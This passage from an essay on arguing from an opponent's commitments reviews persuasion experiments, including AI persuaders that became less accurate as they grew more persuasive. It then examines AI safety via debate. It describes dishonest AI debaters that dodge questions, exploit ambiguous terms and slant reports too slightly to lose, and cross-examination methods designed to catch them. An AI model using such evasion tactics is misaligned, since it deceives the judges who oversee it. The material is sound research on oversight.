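The choice should therefore depend on what the critic wants to find out. If he is asking whether a particular person can keep all of their beliefs, or whether a minister's stated reasons support a law, he should use that person's or minister's commitments and make only the repairs they accept. If he is asking whether God exists or whether the law is a good one, he should look for the best case anyone could make, and he will probably need premises of his own to answer it. A critic can do both in the same article if he makes clear whose view he is discussing at each point. For example, orthodox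 believers have no reason to complain when a critic refutes Kushner's view and attributes it to Kushner.

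## Experiments on whether such arguments change minds

A believer may agree that a critic has described his view fairly and found a contradiction in it, yet go on believing it. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments that give some idea of how often this happens.

Experiments have tested three things that are easy to mix up. In some, people face an inconsistency in their own judgements. In others, a speaker restates a case in terms of values the listener probably holds, a technique called moral reframing. In the newest, a computer tailors a message to personal data such as the reader's age, job and political party.

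The resident in the town council dispute could try all three. She could show the councillor that his own rule forbids the golf grant. She could tell a conservative neighbour that the grant wastes ratepayers' money, although she objects to it because it goes to people who are already well off. Or she could learn that the neighbour is a retired nurse and mention the local clinic in her letter. Only the first is fully an argument from commitments, because the councillor supplied the rule and it implies her conclusion. In the second, she has to guess the neighbour's values from his politics, because he has conceded nothing. In the third, she uses a fact about his old job, which is not a premise.

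### Blaming all Muslims but not all Christians

After a terrorist attack by Muslims, some people hold Muslims in general responsible, though they would not hold white people responsible for a massacre by a white supremacist. In *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018) looked for ways to reduce this collective blame among non-Muslim Americans recruited online. In a first survey, 193 people rated how responsible Muslims in general were for the Paris attacks of November 2015, from 0 (not at all) to 100, and the average was about 36.

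The researchers then compared eight existing short videos. Each of the 1,765 participants watched one of these, a video hostile to Islam, or nothing. Only one of the eight clearly reduced blame, a two-minute interview in which Linda Sarsour, a Muslim American, says that people blame all Muslims for terrorism but don't blame all Christians for Christian extremists. Because one of eight videos could have come out ahead by luck, the researchers repeated the test with 582 new people and got almost the same result. Another group, asked to predict how viewers would react to the interview, had expected it to make no difference.

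Sarsour may also have won viewers over by not fitting their stereotype of a Muslim woman. To test the charge of inconsistency on its own, the researchers designed an activity without her. Participants read about three mass killings by white men who acted in the name of their white identity, among them Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. They rated their own responsibility for each attack and that of White Americans. Next they rated how responsible individual Muslims, such as Ahmad, a bank teller in Jordan, were for an attack by Muslim extremists, and then how responsible Muslims in general were.

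In the first run, participants gave both themselves and White Americans an average of about 10 out of 100. They then blamed Muslims about half as much as did a control group that had not done the activity.

| Test | Blame of Muslims afterwards | Blame in control group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, first test | 20.7 | 29.8 | 0.29 |
| Interview, repeat | 20.5 | 29.9 | 0.31 |
| Activity, first test | 17.8 | 35.5 | 0.47 |
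| Activity, repeat | 11.7 | 34.1 | 0.78 |

The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In the last row, the gap is 22.4 points and the spread is about 29, so d is a little under 0.8. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

People mostly changed the judgement that the comparison was about, and their other attitudes moved less. In the first test of the activity, which had 593 participants across all its conditions, those who completed it were somewhat less willing to sign anti-Muslim petitions (d = 0.26) or support anti-Muslim policies (d = 0.23), but they did not feel significantly warmer towards Muslims. The interview had no significant direct effect on support for such policies in either test.

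In a competing activity, participants guessed what share of recent terrorist attacks in Europe Muslims had committed. They guessed 39 per cent on average, and the researchers then told them that the answer was less than 2 per cent. This correction did not change how much they blamed Muslims collectively, perhaps because someone can accept that Muslims commit few attacks and still hold all Muslims responsible for those few.

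### Avoiding an inconsistency and retreating from one

Participants in the American activity rated their own group before they rated Muslims, so they could avoid being inconsistent because the activity had not first led them to say that Muslims were to blame. Socrates also collected his premises before drawing the conclusion, but Polus had already stated his thesis and had to take it back in front of an audience. Bruneau and colleagues suspect that the activity would work less well on people who had first said that Muslims were to blame, because they might feel trapped and become defensive.

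The order of the questions may also have affected which judgement changed. Suppose a man would blame Muslims at 35 and White Americans at 10, and sees no relevant difference between the two cases. He can become consistent by lowering the first figure or raising the second. But participants answered the question about White Americans first, so only the figure for Muslims was still open when they reached the second question. If the order had been reversed, some participants might have become consistent by blaming White Americans more, and the experiment would have increased blame instead of reducing it.

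Something other than consistency could explain the result. Participants had just put the slider near zero many times in a row, and some may have carried on out of habit. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, suggest that the activity also makes people think of Muslims as separate individuals rather than as a single body that acts together. If so, thinking about individuals such as Ahmad the bank teller may affect participants more than noticing a double standard does.

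A later experiment in Spain gives the consistency explanation some support. Bruneau, Kteily and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, online 2019, print 2020) had White Spaniards do a similar activity, which took about a minute. Berger (2019), in *A simple intervention enduringly reduces anti-Muslim sentiment*, reports that it worked best on people who care most about being consistent. A habit of leaving the slider near zero would not obviously depend on how much people care about consistency.

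*Simple “hypocrisy intervention” reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that those who did the activity blamed Muslims at 16 out of 100 on average, against about 44 in the control group. Berger gives 10 against about 40, possibly for a different question. The accounts also differ about the procedure. The science magazine Cosmos says that all of the 600-plus participants first rated how much they blamed Muslims for the 2016 Brussels bombings, and that those who did the activity then blamed Muslims about half as much for the Paris attacks. In Reynolds's account, the ratings came after the activity. If Cosmos is right, these people retreated from an opinion they had already given, which makes the Spanish result better evidence that exposing an inconsistency can change a mind.

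The American experiments measured blame only immediately afterwards. The researchers in Spain measured it again after a month, when the difference was still significant, and after a year. Berger says the difference held steady for the year, but Cosmos says blame had partly returned while remaining below the control group's, and Reynolds mentions only a trend in that direction. The effect seems to have lasted a month and probably faded after that.

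Between the first two surveys, Muslim extremists killed 16 people in attacks in Spain. Participants who had done the activity blamed Muslims less for these attacks than the control group did. This result is more impressive than the first-day ratings because the attacks were new and close to home, and participants could not have taken an answer about them from the activity.

### Restating a case in the listener's values

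The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer built on research suggesting that American liberals judge political questions mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), people read an environmental message that appealed to purity by describing filth and contamination. Conservatives who read it held environmental views close to those of liberals.

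Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) shows that people rarely appeal to their opponents' values unprompted. When liberals were asked to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9 per cent appealed to conservative values. Only 8 per cent of conservatives appealed to liberal values when asked to persuade liberals to make English the official language. Yet appealing to the other side's values seemed to help. Conservatives were more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are patriotic Americans than after reading about equal rights, and liberals became more favourable to military spending when they read that the forces help poor people get ahead.

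These arguments start from the listener's values, but a listener who rejects their conclusions doesn't contradict himself. A man who prizes patriotism and opposes same-sex marriage can grant that gay couples are patriotic without changing either view. This gives him a reason to support same-sex marriage, but he may think it weaker than his reasons against it.

Matching messages to people's values, personality or other motives made them more persuasive on average across more than 700 experimental tests, though the results varied widely. The gain was largest when the competing message clashed with the listener's motives. Part of the apparent benefit of reframing may therefore come from avoiding arguments that put people off.

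Reframing is harder on a doorstep, because a canvasser doesn't know which values a stranger holds. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, Joshua Kalla, Adam Levine and David Broockman describe one solution, which is to listen for each voter's moral values and then make the case in those terms. They worked with 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for access to them. The canvassers used this approach with 1,034 voters in northern New England. The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, but the evidence that they changed opinions about abortion policy was weaker.

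An earlier experiment with long doorstep conversations about abortion found no effect on attitudes. The contrast suggests that listening for values helped, but the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, report a more discouraging result for argument. In one of their three field experiments, canvassers gave some voters arguments for including unauthorised immigrants. With other voters, they had the same conversation but also exchanged personal stories without judging each other. The arguments alone had no effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, though only slightly (d = 0.08). This effect is about a tenth of the largest in the collective-blame experiments, but Bruneau and colleagues measured theirs within minutes, using the same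 question they had prepared people to answer.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* describes three experiments, the largest with 2,151 Americans, on arguments against technologies such as crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral arguments both persuaded people, but the moral ones led them to see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, while the non-moral ones led them to see it less that way. A speaker who wins over an opponent by reframing her case in moral terms may therefore also make him less willing to compromise.

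Some people don't want to use moral reframing. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals whether they would use reframed messages. Those in favour thought the messages would work, while those against worried about their own integrity. Rawls answered a similar worry by saying that speakers should openly state that they don't hold the premises they argue from. The texts in reframing experiments normally include no such statement, so we can't tell from the results how persuasive these arguments would be with one.

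### Personal data and facts

Computers can now write a different message for every reader, and many people have worried that this would make propaganda much more effective. An experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), seemed to support this worry. Nine hundred people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than the human debaters 64 per cent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the details, it had no clear advantage.

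Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In a 2024 study, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's personal data were not significantly more persuasive than general ones.

The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100. Using personal data to tailor the arguments added about half a point on average. Models told simply to persuade moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, a gain several times larger than that from personalisation.

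Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to use moral reframing, and these were significantly less persuasive than models given the plain instruction. This doesn't refute Feinberg and Willer, who compared short texts on topics chosen because the two sides' values differed. A model in conversation has to work out what its listener values, and each sentence about values leaves less room for evidence, which seems to persuade more when the two compete for space.

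In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then answered those reasons with facts and evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later. In follow-up experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and evidence.

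The model tailored its replies to people's stated reasons, which is much closer to arguing from their commitments than mentioning their age would be. But most of the facts it offered were new to people who believed the theory, so they had not conceded those facts in advance. People do accept premises from outside if they are offered evidence that bears on the reasons they gave. Chesterton's view that we should argue on the other man's grounds or not at all therefore looks wrong as advice about persuasion.

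### Explaining the conflict away

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. People can relieve it by changing their behaviour or their beliefs. Bruneau and colleagues mention two experiments in which people who supported saving water had to recall times when they had wasted it. In one, participants then used less water, as the researchers had hoped. In the other, they decided that rationing water was not so important.

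Tone seems to affect how people respond to such arguments. Two of the unsuccessful videos also exposed double standards. In one, a scholar criticized television presenters for treating all Muslim countries as alike. In the other, an interviewer read people violent passages from what looked like a Quran, then revealed that it was a Bible. Bruneau and colleagues suggest that these videos failed because they were combative or shamed people in public, whereas Sarsour described a double standard without accusing her interviewer of it. This explanation is a guess, because the videos differed in many other ways.

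In experiments by Velez and Liu, which Alam and Gill review, participants described a political view that mattered to them, and ChatGPT wrote counterarguments in different tones. Respectful counterarguments often led people to question their own position, while hostile ones made them more extreme.

The councillor is in a poor position to change his mind, because he has declared his rule many times, the resident confronts him in public, and some of the audience are enjoying it. The resident might do better to ask him privately, before the next application comes in, what his rule implies for golf clubs.

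People who explain a conflict away aren't always being evasive. De Morgan defended the meat-eaters by pointing to a difference between hunting and dining, and a participant in Bruneau's activity may likewise think of a difference between the groups she is rating. Whether that difference justifies her answers is a moral question, which slider ratings can't resolve. An experiment that measures only how much less blame participants assign can't distinguish someone who realized she had no answer to the argument from someone who had an answer but gave way anyway.

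### Bad arguments persuade too

The hostile video in the American experiments was an interview with a Syrian-born woman who described Islam as backward and violent. It raised collective blame by about ten points in both the first test and the repeat, while the Sarsour interview lowered it by nine each time. The two interviews changed opinion by similar amounts in opposite directions, so we can't judge from their persuasiveness which speaker is right about whether ordinary Muslims are to blame for terrorism.

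Ahmad had nothing to do with an attack in Brussels, which is a good reason for anyone not to blame him for it, including someone who blames every group for the crimes of its members. But such a person has no double standard to expose, so the activity would give her no reason to change, as Cosmos points out. Her view is at least as unjust as the one the activity was designed to correct.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the claims their models made. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, GPT-4o produced more statements that sounded like evidence, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. Participants had little chance to check these claims during a conversation of a few minutes, and a judge in an AI debate who cannot look things up has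 the same difficulty.

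## Cross-examination in debates between AI systems

In the persuasion experiments, nobody was there to point out a model's false claims. AI debate adds a second system that benefits from pointing them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell which system argued better about it.

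Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. A system trains by playing many games against copies of itself and learns to do whatever wins. After training, people can use its first answer without running the debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honest answers win more often, and training makes systems honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

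In one example, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alaska's defender points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bali's defender answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this last point, without hearing about other considerations such as the beaches. If Alaska's defender had switched to Hawaii halfway through, it should have lost, even if Hawaii was the best choice, because Bali had already beaten its original answer.

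### An opponent that never gives in

Socrates needed Polus to answer his questions and accept what followed from the answers. A debater in a zero-sum game may concede a minor point to protect the rest of its case, but it has no reason to accept a conclusion that loses it the game. The critic therefore has to convince the judge rather than the opponent.

The debater may not have chosen its answer either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two language models argue about detective stories. The researchers assign one to accuse the culprit and the other to accuse an innocent suspect, whatever the second model's own best guess would be.

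An argument from commitments still works against a debater that was assigned its side, because it doesn't require the opponent to believe what it said. But the critic has less to work with, because a debater that has just received its side has no record like the old speeches and vote that the resident could use against the councillor. Its only certain commitments are the sentences in the transcript, so a dishonest debater benefits from writing sentences that it can later interpret in more than one way.

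### One phrase, two meanings

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI, describes experiments in which people played the debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One player honestly defended the right answer, and the other used any argument that might work to defend a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

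Their early debates let players write what they liked, and did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest player often dodged questions. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. His opponent pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked an unrelated question.

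The researchers then made the players pick one disputed claim at a time and argue about that, in no more than 250 characters. This made dodging harder but led to a new problem. A dishonest player could argue from a claim X that had two meanings:

- In one sense, X is true but does not support the conclusion.
- In the other sense, X supports the conclusion but is false.

If the honest player challenges X, his opponent claims to have meant the true version, but if the honest player accepts X and challenges the step to the conclusion, the opponent claims to have meant the stronger version. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, named after a type of castle whose defenders left the pleasant courtyard for a strong tower when attacked.

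In the iceberg debates, the ice contained a large bubble of air. A player argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But the level doesn't rise, because water has filled the space where the air was. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill over, but its displacement doesn't increase. The argument therefore depends on using "the iceberg" in two senses. Vlastos made the same complaint about "painful" in Socrates' argument with Polus.

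The honest player had only 250 characters to explain the two meanings to a judge who was already confused about icebergs, whereas Vlastos had a whole article. He could ask which meaning his opponent intended, but by then the opponent knew which one would help his own case. The judge also couldn't punish everyone who was vague, because with so little space the honest player was bound to be vague too.

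### Asking a copy

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to question the debater as it was before it knew which meaning it would need. This is impossible with people but easy with software. Under their rules, cross-examination works like this:

1. A debater picks an earlier statement by its opponent and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent from the moment just after it made the statement. The copy knows nothing about the later debate.
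3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
4. The debater can repeat the question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show to the judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that you can ask the same language model again with the other messages removed from its context, without having saved a copy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same procedure as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false.

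The idea appears in the biblical story of Susanna, in which two elders accuse a young woman of committing adultery under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each one which tree it was. One names a mastic and the other an oak, and the crowd turns against them. Copies of a debater are in the elders' position because they cannot hear one another's answers.

Suppose the honest debater asks several copies whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If they consistently say it means only the ice, the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases but disputes that this makes the water spill over. If they consistently include the air, the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases. If each copy picks a meaning at random, the honest debater can show the judge two conflicting answers. When both meanings are equally likely, the chance that ten copies all agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or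 about 1 in 500.

The honest debater also has to decide which step to attack, which is easier if it knows how the opponent will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume it does know, because both debaters are copies of one model. A commenter on their post objected that two copies could spend their effort on different things, just as two equally good puzzle-solvers given separate puzzles would each know only their own puzzle. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal calculations as well as their training, though nobody was sure of the details.

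Barnes told Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was unworkable because an opponent can ask about almost anything. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead. Under the new rule, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked immediately afterwards. A debater is thus committed to answers it has never given, a little like Walton's "dark-side" commitments. The critic can ask the earlier version about them, before it has a motive to deny them.

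Human debaters can only approximate this kind of cross-examination. In one version by Barnes and colleagues, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If a debater suspects that her opponent has changed his meaning, the opponent's partner returns, reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question the opponent did. The accuser's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and the accuser's side wins if he can tell which answer came from the opponent's partner. The researchers had not tested these rules. One commenter noticed that a team about to lose could make an accusation at random, since the accuser's partner would guess right half the time.

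### Nine primes up to twenty

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of how many primes there are up to 20. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The correct answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but a dishonest debater claims that there are nine.

There really are four primes from 11 to 20, so a total of nine requires five up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four. The dishonest debater defends its figure of five by saying that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two more "between 5 and 10".

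The phrase "between 5 and 10" could include 5 or leave it out.

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Primes in that range | Are there two? | Can the debater add them to the three up to 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because 5 would count twice |
| No | 7 | No | Yes, but the total is then four |

Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can use whichever row suits it. It can name 5 and 7 if the honest debater disputes the figure of two, or say that the ranges don't overlap if the honest debater disputes the addition.

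So the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols for "greater than", "less than" and "equal to". In the example, the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the figure of two, and the judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the figure and disputed the addition.

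### A liar whose figures add up

The dishonest debater in this example can be refuted from its own commitments only if it counts 5 twice, which the judge can see without knowing which numbers are prime. If it counts 5 only once, its figures are consistent, since three primes up to 5, two from 6 to 10 and four from 11 to 20 make nine. To reject them, the judge has to know something about the numbers from 6 to 10 that the debater has not admitted.

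The honest debater can make this outside check very small. It could ask which two numbers from 6 to 10 are prime, and if the opponent answers 7 and 9, the judge only needs to know that 9 is 3 times 3. This last step is external criticism, because the opponent hasn't accepted that 9 is composite. Arguing from the opponent's commitments has narrowed the dispute to whether 9 is prime, but it can't settle that question. Similarly, if Susanna's accusers had agreed on a tree in advance, Daniel would have needed another witness from the garden to show that they were lying.

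Irving and colleagues had already used prime-counting to show how a debate can narrow a dispute that is far too big for the judge to check directly. Suppose a debater gives a false total for the primes up to about a million. It must also give totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge can see whether these add up to the whole. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and the honest debater points to it. The two sides then divide that half in the same way. After 20 divisions they are arguing about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime, so the judge needs only some addition and one outside check instead of a million.

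The final check can be a human judgment instead of arithmetic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine a debater reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that the study has a clear flaw. If its opponent disputes the estimate, the study goes to human raters, and the debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The judge can decide without reading the other studies, but only by asking people outside the debate. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

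### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, gives a more exact idea of what cross-examination adds. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program and asked which questions ideal debaters could settle in front of it. They found that these were the problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

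The proof relies on halving, as in the prime example. A debater reports what a long calculation looks like at the start, the middle and the end. If the end is wrong, the mistake lies in the first half or the second, and the opponent says which. They repeat this with that half until they reach a single step that the judge can check.

Halving works if the judge can read a full description of the calculation's state at any step. If the computer's memory holds far more than the judge can read, the debater can only summarise it. A summary of the midpoint might fit two different states, one that follows from the start and another that leads to the false result, even though no single state does both. The dishonest debater can then defend whichever half its opponent attacks.

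With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of its opponent about any single digit of the midpoint. If the copies always agree, they have in effect committed themselves to the whole midpoint without anyone writing it out, and the honest debater can find the false step. If they disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. This extends debate to NEXP, a class of problems in which a "yes" answer may have a proof that is too long for anyone to read but that a computer with enough time could check. Mathematicians believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE but have not proved it.

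These results assume that both debaters always find the best move, however much calculation that takes. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post comparing several such schemes, notes that debate reaches a smaller complexity class if we count only problems whose answers the judge could verify himself. Barnes told Filan something similar. Real models may solve some very hard problems with clever tricks, but nobody should expect them to solve every problem in NEXP.

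Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore proposed a less demanding version, in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation of manageable length, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side never has to do much more work than solving the problem would take. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) found that the judge needs to read only 23 binary digits for a calculation of about a million elementary operations. Twenty digits identify the disputed operation, and the other three give its two inputs and its claimed result. The paper also calls this procedure cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy.

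Both versions work only if the honest debater can find the mistake. When it knows that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it, the argument is obfuscated, and cross-examination doesn't remove that difficulty.

### Dodging the question

A copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since its statement, but it knows that an opponent may be trying to trap it. It could answer that the question is badly framed, or that neither suggested meaning is quite right. Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater needs specific claims to make its case. If a copy refuses to say whether C is true, the honest debater can show the judge that refusal whenever its opponent later relies on C. The honest debater can also rephrase the question and, if the copies keep dodging, quote their answers as evidence of evasion. Barnes and colleagues admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might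 still defeat the method.

Barnes and colleagues also worry about how cross-examination would affect training. A debater gains if its opponent cannot predict its answers, but its own copies have to agree with one another. Since the opponent is a copy too, this is like rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical twins, where teammates must make the same move but cannot talk in private. The researchers suspect that the game has no stable solution, so systems might keep changing their strategies instead of settling on honesty.

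A debater that has contradicted itself can also try to explain the contradiction away, as the town clerk did for the council's annual report. Language models may become good at this. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asks models to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true, and another model judges whether each explanation resolves the conflict. The judge rejected almost all of the explanations that the researchers had designed to sound relevant without resolving anything. This suggests that a judge can catch empty excuses, but an explanation can resolve a contradiction and still be false. A debater could invent one after seeing both answers, though the honest side could then ask earlier copies of that debater whether they had meant it.

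### When an honest debater slips

Honest witnesses contradict one another too. Two people who had really seen Susanna with a lover might have remembered different trees. An honest debater may also have good reasons to use a term in two senses, or may give different answers to the same obscure question. Commenters on Barnes and colleagues' post worried about trick questions like "if a tree falls in the forest", and about answers that differ only in wording, such as "dog" and "canine".

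The rule that lets a debater ask ten times and show one answer makes this worse. Suppose an honest copy gives a wrong or misleading answer 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such answer in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A dishonest opponent could therefore make an honest debater look inconsistent in four debates out of ten. If copies make a mistake only 1 per cent of the time, this falls to about one debate in ten.

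The judge should take this into account. Suppose she knows that exactly one of the two debaters is honest, and at first has no idea which. Suppose also that cross-examination exposes a contradiction in 90 per cent of dishonest debaters. When she sees that one of them has contradicted itself, the probability that it is the dishonest one is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40) ≈ 0.69

if honest copies slip 5 per cent of the time, and about 0.90 if they slip 1 per cent of the time. The contradiction is the same in both cases, but it is much better evidence when honest debaters rarely slip.

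The judge would do better still if she could see all ten answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the judge and both debaters question copies of both sides. An honest debater that had made a mistake in one answer could then show the judge the other nine, and the judge could ask the question again herself.

### When refuting one side supports the other

The calculation assumes that one debater is honest. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge in their rules that exactly one player is trying to be as helpful as possible and make true claims. A judge who believes this can infer from one debater's lie that the other's answer is right, which nobody could do in the town council dispute. She can also take as true anything both debaters accept, so cross-examination gives her some agreed claims to rely on.

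Without that assumption, Locke's warning applies, and both sides may be wrong. If one debater says that there are nine primes up to 20 and the other says seven, refuting nine doesn't show that seven is right. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the first answer is right, that the second is right, and that neither is. She then sees the second debater contradict itself. With the more favourable figures above (a contradiction in 90 per cent of debaters with a wrong answer and about 10 per cent of those with a right one), the probability that the first answer is right rises from 0.33 to only about 0.47, so it is still more likely wrong than right.

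Some experiments guarantee the condition by design. In the detective stories, one of the two suspects is guilty and the other is innocent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one debater, Alice, answers a mathematics question, and the other, Bob, wins if and only if her answer is incorrect. Bob therefore only has to show that Alice is wrong, without defending a rival answer.

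Even then, a contradiction may discredit an argument without discrediting the answer. A debater can accuse the guilty suspect but give two different times for the murder, both wrong. In the mathematics debates, the judge's instructions base the decision only on whether Alice's original solution is correct. But they also count a solution as incorrect if it cites an advanced theorem without proving it, so Alice can give the right number and lose.

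Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be false. They argue that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy when one side is honest, then honesty is the best strategy and systems should learn it. This may justify telling judges to make the assumption during training, but it is a weaker reason to rely on a particular verdict. Barnes told Filan that a transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser played reasonably well and raised the objections that mattered. She and her colleagues also worry that systems may have to learn honesty gradually, and that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become slightly less dishonest.

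### Tests with language models

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several debates between people. To test whether it works with language models, researchers would need to question copies of the debaters about their earlier statements, count how often honest and dishonest debaters contradict themselves, and check whether judges notice. Recent experiments on AI debate come close to such a test in different ways.

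In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued about whether a claim was true or false, and human judges could question either copy in each of three rounds. This tests whether judges benefit from asking questions. But each debater answers after reading the debate so far, so it can choose the most convenient meaning for its earlier statements. Questioning an earlier copy of the debater is meant to prevent this.

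The detective-story debates have three stages, in which the models reconstruct the scene, argue for their suspects and rebut each other, but no stage for questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares full debates with a version in which the judge sees only the first answer and the critic's opening objection, so researchers can tell how much the later exchange adds. They could test cross-examination in a similar way, by having one group of judges read a debate with the copies' answers and another group read the same debate without them.

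Some researchers want to combine cross-examination with newer forms of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) discusses debates about AI research, where a good plan may depend on judgement and be hard to defend step by step. The paper examines a newer protocol and says that cross-examination avoids a problem that affects this protocol. It expresses the hope that future protocols will have the advantages of both. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists bringing counterarguments and cross-examination back into the newer protocol as an open problem.

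Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, raise a different concern that would remain even if every verdict were right. A debater can often win with any of several true arguments and choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, a system debating a drug's safe dose might discuss only one manufacturer's products and leave the judge with a good opinion of the company. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that a debater under cross-examination can slant its reports too slightly to lose, and that what the reports reveal about an unrelated matter can add up over many rounds. Their partial remedy is to have the cross-examiner look for a persistent slant across several rounds as well as for errors in single answers. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of slant they studied.

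## Prover-estimator debate and flaws nobody can find

Cross-examination holds a debater to the meaning of its words. If a speaker states her opinions as probabilities, a critic can also hold her to those numbers, most simply by offering her two bets.

Suppose a woman says the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and the probability of no rain is 0.5. If she means it, she should be willing to pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1.00 if it rains, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1.00 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so she gets back 1.00 and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

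The bookmaker needs no opinion about the weather, because he takes both prices from her. By the rule that applied to Polus, her doubts about two incompatible statements should add up to at least 1. They are 0.3 and 0.5, so they fall short by 0.2, which is the amount she loses. Similarly, the man who was 0.9 sure of each of three statements that could not all be true would pay 2.70 for three tickets. At most two of them could win, so he would lose at least 0.70.

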